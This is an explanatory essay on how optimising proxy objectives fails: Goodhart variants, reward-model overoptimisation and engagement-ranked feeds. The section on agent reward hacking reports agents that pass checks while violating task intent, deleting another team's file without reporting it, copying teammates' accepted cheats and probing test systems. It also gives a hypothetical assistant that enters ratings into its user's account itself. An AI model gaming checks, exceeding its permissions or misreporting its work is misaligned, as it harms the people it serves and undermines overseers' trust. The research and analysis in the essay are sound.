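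Neth also argues that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose nothing could be worse for you than −100. Then the set of feasible states with a utility of at least −100 contains every feasible state. These states extend downwards without limit once you ignore the lower bounds, so the set is unbounded and Compactness fails. But there could well be a limit to how bad a life can get, and a proxy could still do harm within that limit. Neth shows this by squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. The ranking of states is unchanged and the machine still ends up in the same corner, but Compactness no longer holds. Compactness therefore can't be what makes proxies fail, since it depends on the numerical scale we use to express someone's preferences.

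Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some omitted feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state.

Under Minimal Balance, no best state has all the omitted features at their minimum. Maximising the proxy drives them there, so it never produces a best state, and the ideal proxy loss is positive. Under Actual Balance, the person eventually ends up worse off than if the machine had done nothing, so the actual proxy loss is positive too. The person at (3, 3) satisfies both conditions. The person at (2, 2) satisfies only Minimal Balance, since a state without beauty can be worth 4.25, more than the 4 they started with.

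Extrapolated values very probably satisfy Minimal Balance for any objective based on clicks or ratings. Minimal Balance would fail only if the best life available to someone contained the least possible amount of everything the objective leaves out. Actual Balance is less certain, because it also depends on how well the person is doing already. Someone who is starving may be better off with a machine that maximises calories, even if it makes every meal as dull as possible, but a person who already eats well has more to lose from such a machine. Narrow objectives are likely to do the most good where a single recorded need is badly unmet.

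Neth's conditions also require less of a person's values than Compactness does. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, which may be incomplete, and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states. This is useful because a person's legitimate extrapolations can disagree. Greenie's ideal selves want different careers, but suppose they would all rank her present life above any life without friends. Then a machine that sacrifices her friendships to raise its score has made her worse off according to every one of those extrapolations.

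All these results concern the long run. The theorem describes the state the machine approaches as it maximises the proxy, and Neth emphasises that it doesn't show how quickly the machine gets there. True utility might rise for years before it falls, or it might fall from the first step. A machine that stops well short of the maximum might leave the person better off, as it would by stopping at (3.58, 3) in the example. Predicting when the decline will begin requires knowing how the particular system searches.

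### Objectives that are wrong without being incomplete

Clicks fit this model awkwardly, because people don't usually value clicks. Designers record them because they believe clicks go along with something people do value. Neth points out that the theorem still applies, since it requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it measures. Suppose someone cares about being rested and a machine maximises the number of steps they take each day. Active people may also sleep better, so steps and rest rise together, but only over the range of ordinary days. Walking and sleeping compete for the same 24 hours, so a machine that pushed the step count as high as possible would cut into the person's sleep.

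A proxy can also cover every feature and still get something wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train an agent and approve it if its values differ from the human ones on no more than a fraction β of the states, and the approved agent then optimises the world. Cross and colleagues call the agent's values catastrophic if, whatever optimisation method it uses, the expected human value falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power grows without limit.

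They illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches:

| Outcome | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right for three of the four outcomes, but it still causes the crash. If humans regard no state as perfect, catastrophic values can pass the researchers' test whenever the test allows an error on even one state. With twenty switches there are about a million outcomes, so the researchers would have to keep the error rate below one in a million. The test can be looser if humans regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophe then requires the agent to be wrong about all of those states and the worst one. If the states form a continuous range, catastrophic values can pass however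 strict the test is.

These theorems concern what a test can rule out, and they don't show that training is likely to produce an agent with the one fatal error. Real errors may be mostly small and scattered, and a random error is much more likely to affect one of the many indifferent states than to rank the worst state highest. But damaging errors do occur without anyone designing them, as with the scorer that kept the robot arm from opening its drawer.

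### Hackable objectives

Actual Balance compares the end of optimisation with the beginning. A more cautious designer might want to know that no improvement in the score, at any point, could make the person worse off. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn this into a definition. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

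J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of each room | Proxy value of each room | Hackable? | A pair that the proxy misorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
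| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone scores above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom score above kitchen alone |

The designer can leave out the kitchen in the first row and ignore real differences between the rooms in the third. But a slightly larger omission or difference makes the proxy hackable, and it would be hard to guess how large is too large without knowing the true values.

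The unhackable proxies can also become hackable if the robot may clean a room with some probability, instead of always or never cleaning it. In the first row, for example, one policy might clean the attic with a probability of 10% and do nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen, which is a third of the job. The proxy scores the first policy at 0.1 and the second at 0, so it ranks the first higher, even though their true values are 0.1 and 1.

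The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If the set of available policies contains an open set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy score. A designer therefore can't escape the theorem by training the system until only high-scoring policies are left. A proxy that simplifies the person's values in a way that changes the ranking is hackable, unless it gives every policy the same value.

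The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result, which fails if the policies all lie along a single line, meaning that they differ only in how far they shift the same mixture of actions. Any non-trivial reward either rises or falls throughout such a line, so two non-trivial reward functions must rank the policies in the same order or in reverse.

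The exception could matter for stand-ins that choose among a few options, such as two or three treatments, because a narrow objective can be perfectly safe for such a choice. But the theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists. To check that a particular proxy is safe, a designer would have to know how the person ranks the options, and would then have little need for the proxy.

Extrapolated values easily satisfy most of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends on the current situation and action. The values of someone who cares about keeping promises don't fit unless the description of the situation includes what they have promised, but one can usually add that. The conclusion is correspondingly modest, because a hackable proxy is one that could lead optimisation astray. Skalse and colleagues say their definition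 is arguably too strict, since it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies it misorders. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would have a low proxy score and a very high true value, but nobody needs to worry about missing it.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which is closer to what a user would want to know. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the system's behaviour before optimisation. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true value than the reference policy. This is almost the same as Neth's actual proxy loss being positive, with the reference policy in place of the status quo. On this definition, the person who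 starts at (2, 2) has an unhackable proxy, although it is still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition because of the decline after (4, 2).

Any definition based on rankings also leaves out how a system learns. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that errors in a reward function can slow training even if they don't change the ranking of policies. An unhackable proxy might therefore be of little use in practice, because the system could stay at a mediocre policy for a very long time.

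### How much a safe objective would have to contain

If almost every simplification is risky, how detailed must an objective be before a powerful agent can safely pursue it? In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy try to give a minimum in bits. They assume that the agent knows its environment completely and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They also assume that true reward lies between −1 and 1.

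They define catastrophe using two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or what the designer wants. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which will probably fall over and lie there. This is useless, but it leaves the world much as it was. The primordial value is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants. Such an agent would rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines.

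Nearly all the possible ways of rearranging a kitchen are worse for its owner than the present arrangement, and the same is surely true of a planet. A person's extrapolated values plausibly rank outcomes this way. An incompetent agent is therefore safer than a competent one with the wrong goal, because it is less able to change things.

Marklund and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward, which is the number of bits that the proxy contains about what the designer wants:

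information ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. D measures how far the safety threshold is above the primordial value, after an allowance for the variation in primordial outcomes. (More exactly, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins, whose chances of landing heads are the threshold and the adjusted primordial value.)

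A simple case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose someone sorts all possible outcomes at random into a million boxes. One box is then opened, and the agent takes the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The designer has to fix the score beforehand without knowing which box will be opened, so a safe outcome has to score highest in most of the boxes. This takes a certain amount of information per box. The number of boxes corresponds to 1/p, and the information per box to D.

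For illustration, if the threshold is 0.5 and the adjusted primordial value is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being available, the objective then needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such comparisons would need more than two billion of them.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger figure for a coding agent that maintains a company's software. They suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the objective would have to provide for millions or billions of outcomes. This seems too pessimistic. In their own analysis, the information needed per box depends on how rare safe outcomes are, and picking out some safe outcome takes much less information than fully describing one particular future. If one outcome in a thousand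 is safe, about ten bits are enough. The bound becomes extremely large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, or if the agent can hardly ever reach any given one.

The bound also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that someone hates one outcome gives no information about any other. Human values clearly don't meet this assumption. A person who refuses to drink bleach at breakfast will also refuse it at lunch, so a designer doesn't have to specify both.

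Marklund and colleagues recognise this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups, with rewards equal within each group and independent between groups. They argue that such generalisation is still unlikely to help much. In a predictable environment, if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, the group is no easier to reach than any one of its members, so 1/p stays as large as before.

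The groups of outcomes that people care about probably don't behave like this. "She is alive and well next year" covers a huge number of outcomes. A capable agent could reach at least one of them in almost any environment, although it could hardly ever bring about one exact sequence of events, so p is close to 1 and the bound is small. The theorem also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what the environment makes possible, but people's values develop in the world they live in and partly adapt to it. The theorem therefore gives good reason to think that a safe objective needs more information as the range of situations widens, but it doesn't establish that specifying a person's extrapolated values would take an impossible amount.

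### Why a weak optimiser can use a poor objective

The same paper proves a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law, for an agent whose capability is limited by keeping it close to the best of the uninformed policies. The agent maximises its proxy score multiplied by a number λ, minus a penalty for moving away from these starting policies, so a small λ means gentle optimisation. However few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy of at most that many bits, and some λ above zero, for which the agent does better on average than the contemporary value. The only other requirement is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

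The proof shows why a little optimisation can be safe when a lot is not. Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by adding random noise to a faint copy of the true reward. Because the noise is independent of the true reward, its effect cancels out on average, while the faint copy always pushes the agent towards policies with higher true reward. The first small step therefore helps, by an amount proportional to how much the starting policies differ in true value. A large step is more dangerous because the agent can then search for outcomes where the noise is high.

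*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for certain ways of selecting among a language model's outputs, true reward changes direction at most once as selection pressure increases. If it has risen and started to fall, more pressure will not bring it back up. A designer who could measure true reward would therefore have a reason to stop when it started to fall.

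Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, and the benefit may be tiny. It also requires the noise to be unrelated to what the person wants. Proxies based on behaviour often have errors that are all in the same direction, as in the pantry example. In the invented figures, the pantry's owner is best off with three bags of crisps a week. If she already gets three, even a slight push to eat more will leave her worse off.

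## A learned reward model optimised too hard

The pantry's score always errs in the same direction, so harder optimisation predictably harms the pantry's owner. But a proxy that is right on average, overrating options as often as it underrates them, can still mislead a system that searches for the highest score. Engineers who train language models often face this problem because they use reward models, neural networks that learn from human comparisons to score a language model's answers. A reward model has errors, and training searches for the answers it scores highest.

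### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* starts with an auction for an item worth $10 to everyone. Each bidder offers an honest estimate that is as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low. The bids are right on average, but the winner probably bid too much. Similarly, anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate has probably overestimated its value, which decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

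The curse is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. In Arbital's example, five options are worth $10 each, and their estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2. Another five options are worth −$20 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Although none of the estimates is biased, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because at least one of the five noisy estimates usually exceeds all the accurate ones.

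The overestimate also grows with the number of options searched. If all the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of ten estimates is on average about 1.5 too high. The highest of a thousand is about 3.2 too high, and the highest of a million about 4.9. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this problem when a powerful AI chooses options by their estimated value to humans. Even without ill will, the AI tends to choose options that the proxy overrates, because overrating raises their scores. A more powerful AI will find errors that a weaker one would miss.

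The usual remedy is to adjust high estimates towards what such options are normally worth, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. This would work for the ten options above, where the noise is known. Arbital replies that an AI would have to estimate the noise too, and that a wide search will find options whose noise it has underestimated. An AI that is unsure about human values might also avoid options whose value is uncertain, but this protects people only while it remains unsure. If its designers have defined human values wrongly, the AI can become certain of the wrong values and will then no longer treat a shout of "stop!" as evidence.

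### Ordinary errors and freak errors

How much of a high score is real depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that a score is the sum of a true value and an independent error, that both are normally distributed, and that both average zero. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show, the expected true value is then

score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

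where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If value and error have the same spread, an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. If the error has twice the standard deviation, the expected value falls to 0.8. The person gets less than the score promised, but the option with the highest score is still the best choice.

This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones that have the same average and standard deviation. The chance of a heavy-tailed error near x is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². True value is normally distributed in both columns, and an option picked at random is worth 0 on average.

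| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely combines a value of about 5 with an error of about 5, because a single deviation of 10 is far rarer than two of 5. With heavy-tailed errors, the score more likely comes from one very large error, and the option is probably ordinary. Up to a score of about 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is slightly better than the normal one, so an auditor who checked only ordinary options would see no sign of the problem.

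Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove when each pattern occurs, assuming that value and error are independent and that value has a finite average. Search eventually becomes useless if two conditions hold:

- The errors are subexponential. The chance that two independent errors add up to more than t approaches twice the chance that one error exceeds t, so a very large total nearly always comes from one very large error.
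- True value has a sufficiently thinner tail. For some p greater than 1, the chance that value exceeds t, multiplied by t to the power p, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds t.

The expected value of options scoring at least t then approaches the average value of all options as t grows. Search succeeds if the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of an error above t, as it does for normal errors. In that case, expected value rises without limit, provided true value has no upper bound. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first case, since the person does about as well, on average, as with a random choice.

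On the way there, though, a higher score can indicate a worse option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study options worth between 0 and 1 whose errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Suppose errors above any high threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. A worthless option needs an error of at least 10 to score at least 10, and such errors average 15. An option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9, and such errors average 13.5, for an average score of 14.5. So among options that score at least 10, the worthless ones score higher on average.

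El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selectively one can safely choose options using a proxy. If the proxy's correlation with true value is ρ, the top fraction selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1). A correlation of 0.9 would allow discarding only about half of the options, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the limit depends on the distributions. In another of their cases, where true value also follows a power law, the harm begins only when selection reaches about one option in four million.

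### When errors depend on value

All this assumes that the size of the error is independent of the option's true value, which is implausible for most proxies of human values. Smiles are a good sign of happiness among ordinary people, but Arbital gives the example of an AI that maximises smiles by filling the world with tiny molecular smiley faces, leaving nobody happy. The proxy's error there arises because molecular smiles have no connection to happiness, not because random noise happened to come out high. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

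They also warn that assumptions that seem sufficient to replace it often aren't. For example, suppose that true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every option with a value above 1 or below −1, and its errors on the ordinary options in between are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. This proxy is more accurate than one with the same errors everywhere. But an option with a very high score is almost certainly an ordinary one that the proxy has overrated, so its expected value never rises above 1. If the proxy made the same errors on excellent options, it would overrate some of them too, and searching harder would keep finding better options.

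*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that value and error are independent, and considers two cases. In the first, value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error. Harder search then keeps raising true value, whatever the correlation between the two. But a joint normal distribution assumes that score and value are related in the same way at extreme scores as at ordinary ones, which is what is in doubt. In the second case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where true value is smallest. Harder search then drives true value to its minimum, rather than back to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that true value can fall without limit if the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors.

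El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a single user for 100 rounds. The user has a fixed underlying preference. Each round, they say whether they would like more or less of some quality, but their answer is partly a habit formed by what they have already seen. The designers know the user's preference but underestimate how quickly the habit forms. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the version that scores highest on the measure, at 61,099, gives the user a satisfaction of only 986, while another version gives 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that one wrong assumption about how a person changes can deprive them of nearly all the satisfaction the system could have provided, even when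 the measure correlates well with satisfaction overall.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways a proxy can fail when it is optimised, and Gao and colleagues apply these to reward models. Suppose Ruth lets an assistant choose her novels, and it looks for those with the highest predicted star rating.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Ruth once gave five stars to a mediocre thriller because she read it on a perfect holiday, so the assistant overrates similar thrillers. Its top choice is probably good but not as good as predicted.

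*Extremal* failure occurs when search leaves the range in which the proxy was learned. Ruth has read novels of 150 to 500 pages and rated the longer ones higher, so the assistant now sends her one of 4,000 pages.

In *causal* failure, the proxy measures something that accompanies value without producing it. Ruth finishes the novels she loves within a few days. The assistant therefore picks very short books, which she also finishes quickly, but their shortness doesn't make her enjoy them more.

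*Adversarial* failure requires someone or something to manipulate the proxy. If the assistant has access to Ruth's account, it could enter the five-star ratings itself.

More ratings of the same kind would help with the noise but do little about the other failures, since no number of ratings of ordinary novels will reveal what Ruth thinks of one with 4,000 pages. An engineer therefore needs to know why a proxy has become unreliable before deciding whether to collect more data, collect different data, run an experiment or restrict the system's access.

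### The over-optimisation curves

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured the damage from over-optimisation in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough true scores from people would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

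They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. To measure how far either method had moved the outputs from those of the original model, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores fitted these curves:

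best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in gold score over the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the method and the proxy. With both methods, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula came from runs with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

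The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain is lost only at about 200 billion. Best-of-n therefore optimises fairly gently, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model produced by the last step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

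Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues had expected a larger language model to exploit the proxy sooner, but the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for the only two sizes they compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

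Normal, independent noise can't explain these results by itself, because it would never make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think that noise accounts for part of the gap between proxy and gold scores from the start, and that the later fall is mainly extremal failure, as the answers become unlike those the proxy was trained on. Heavy-tailed errors could also explain the fall. Kwa and colleagues looked for them by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models, and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and these weren't the reward models Gao and colleagues studied in 2022, but the extremal explanation still seems more likely.

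The experiment's main limitation is that its gold standard was a model, so it measured how far a proxy departs from the labels but not how far the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that reproduced those human judgements perfectly would still have rewarded the trick. If Ruth's star ratings record how she feels on the last page, there is a further gap between those ratings and her considered opinion of the book, which these curves don't measure.

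### Stronger judges and exact checkers

Programming offers a better gold standard, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) used 60 small tasks, each of which was to find a program that turned eight given inputs into the right outputs. A learned scorer judged programs by which operations they contained, without running them. A program picked at random got about 8% of the outputs right. Choosing among 2,048 candidates by running them raised this to 83%. When the learned scorer chose instead, accuracy peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 10% by 2,048, little better than a random pick.

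A true score doesn't always collapse like this. In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, the learned scorer's results levelled off. Reddy M and Karmakar also tested language models as judges of ordinary coding problems. A weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger judge held up significantly better. They then had a language model try to write answers that would fool the judge, but this didn't raise the judge's scores. Selecting the highest-scoring of many honest answers did produce large gaps between the judge's score and the true one, which shows that the optimiser's curse can operate without any deceptive answers.

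Their figures also show that a scorer's correlation with the truth is a poor guide to its performance under search. In the larger set of programs, a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the gain from exact checking. The language-model judges had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 74% of the gain when choosing among 32 answers, because they were good at recognising the best answers despite scoring answers poorly in general. An auditor who reports only a correlation could therefore reject a useful stand-in and approve a worse one.

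The most severe result came from reinforcement learning, where the share of tests that the programs passed fell by 90% as training raised the score from a fixed reward model. These experiments are small and much simpler than the settings in which companies train leading models. But they reproduce the rise and fall in the 2022 curves using a gold standard that isn't a model, which removes the main doubt about those curves.

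Exact checkers also have limits. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same score to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess with an invented justification. A system that can edit files may also rewrite the tests. A person's extrapolated values don't have even an imperfect checker, because nobody can run Ruth's reflection and compare the output. The nearest substitute is the record of considered choices that the reflection test requires.

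### How often current agents game a task

Adversarial failure now occurs in practice because AI agents carry out long tasks with access to files, tools and the internet. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". This definition is broader than that of Skalse and colleagues, which concerns pairs of reward functions.

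In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. This freed the space as requested, but in a way that nobody who made the request would have wanted.

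The table shows the share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures for the GPT and Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and those for the Claude and Grok models come from a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

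| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Wang and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. These rates don't fit a simple version of that hypothesis, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest public models yet rarely cheat. A capable model can presumably find more ways to cheat, but how often it uses them also depends on how its developer trained it.

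The rates also depend heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, with no example to follow. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. A low rate for an agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent behaves in a team.

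Telling models not to cheat helps, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more often when told not to. Some agents also switched from searching the web for solutions, which the instructions mentioned, to probing the test system.

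Measured rates of cheating can also be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in records of other models' reasoning and actions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. In Kouremetis's study, models given no special instructions passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have been badly misled.

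## A social media feed trained on engagement

Most people use feeds every day that are ranked by a narrow objective, engagement. The ranking algorithm predicts how a user will react to each available post and puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked posts using predictions of ten reactions, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

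Platforms have enormous data for such predictions, so a feed can do very well on the prediction test, but the reflection test is harder to pass.

### A user with two decision-makers

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a hypothetical platform that aims only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. In the model, each user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The model treats system 2's preferences as the person's real ones.

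After each video, system 1 acts first. With probability p, the video appeals to it and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. After each video, system 2 still wants more with probability q, the "span". While it does, a video is worth v on average. By watching any video, the user gives up W, the value they could have gained by doing something else.

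A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − q) videos on average, each with a net worth of v − W. From then on the user would like to leave, but can't until system 1 loses interest. That takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the parts gives

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

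net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. Making the content more moreish increases the value of the first formula and decreases the value of the second.

Suppose Ruth watches short videos in the evening. Let W be 1 and q be 0.9, so she wants ten videos on average. The table compares two platforms that make their videos increasingly moreish. On the first, a video is always worth 3 to her. On the second, the moreish videos are also better, so the average value is 3 + 1.6p.

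| Moreishness (p) | Videos she watches | Benefit, first platform | Benefit, second platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 17 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 | 25.4 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 | 16.2 |

On the first platform, viewing nearly triples while almost all of Ruth's benefit disappears. If p rises further to 0.96, using the app would give her a benefit of −4, so she stops opening it and her viewing drops from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero. On the second platform, engagement and benefit rise together only until p reaches 0.75. The two platforms record identical viewing figures in every row, so neither platform's operators could tell from session lengths whether it was helping her.

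The formulas also show why a platform whose experiments measure only session length might reject a change that helps its users. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as an item with low moreishness and low value, but a high span because it does nothing to satisfy the wish for content. Suppose the first platform, with p at 0.95, replaces one video in ten with a break that has no value or moreishness for Ruth and does not satisfy her wish for content. p falls to 0.855, the average value falls to 2.7, and q rises to 0.91. She sees about 17 items instead of 29, and her benefit rises from 1 to about 13.

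In the model, users correctly foresee how much they will gain from a session, so no feed can leave them worse off on average than having no feed. This assumption may be too optimistic, because someone who underestimates how hard it will be to stop might keep opening the app even though it leaves them worse off.

### When engagement is a good guide

In this model, the feed that maximises engagement can be worse for the user than the best available feed for only two reasons. Its content may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span but a lower value. The second can happen without any impulsive behaviour. Suppose Ruth has a dripping tap, and one clear video on how to fix it would be worth 12 to her, or 11 after subtracting 1 for her time. A series that spreads the same instructions over ten videos, each worth 2 before the same subtraction, would give her 10, so she would watch ten times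 as much and be slightly worse off.

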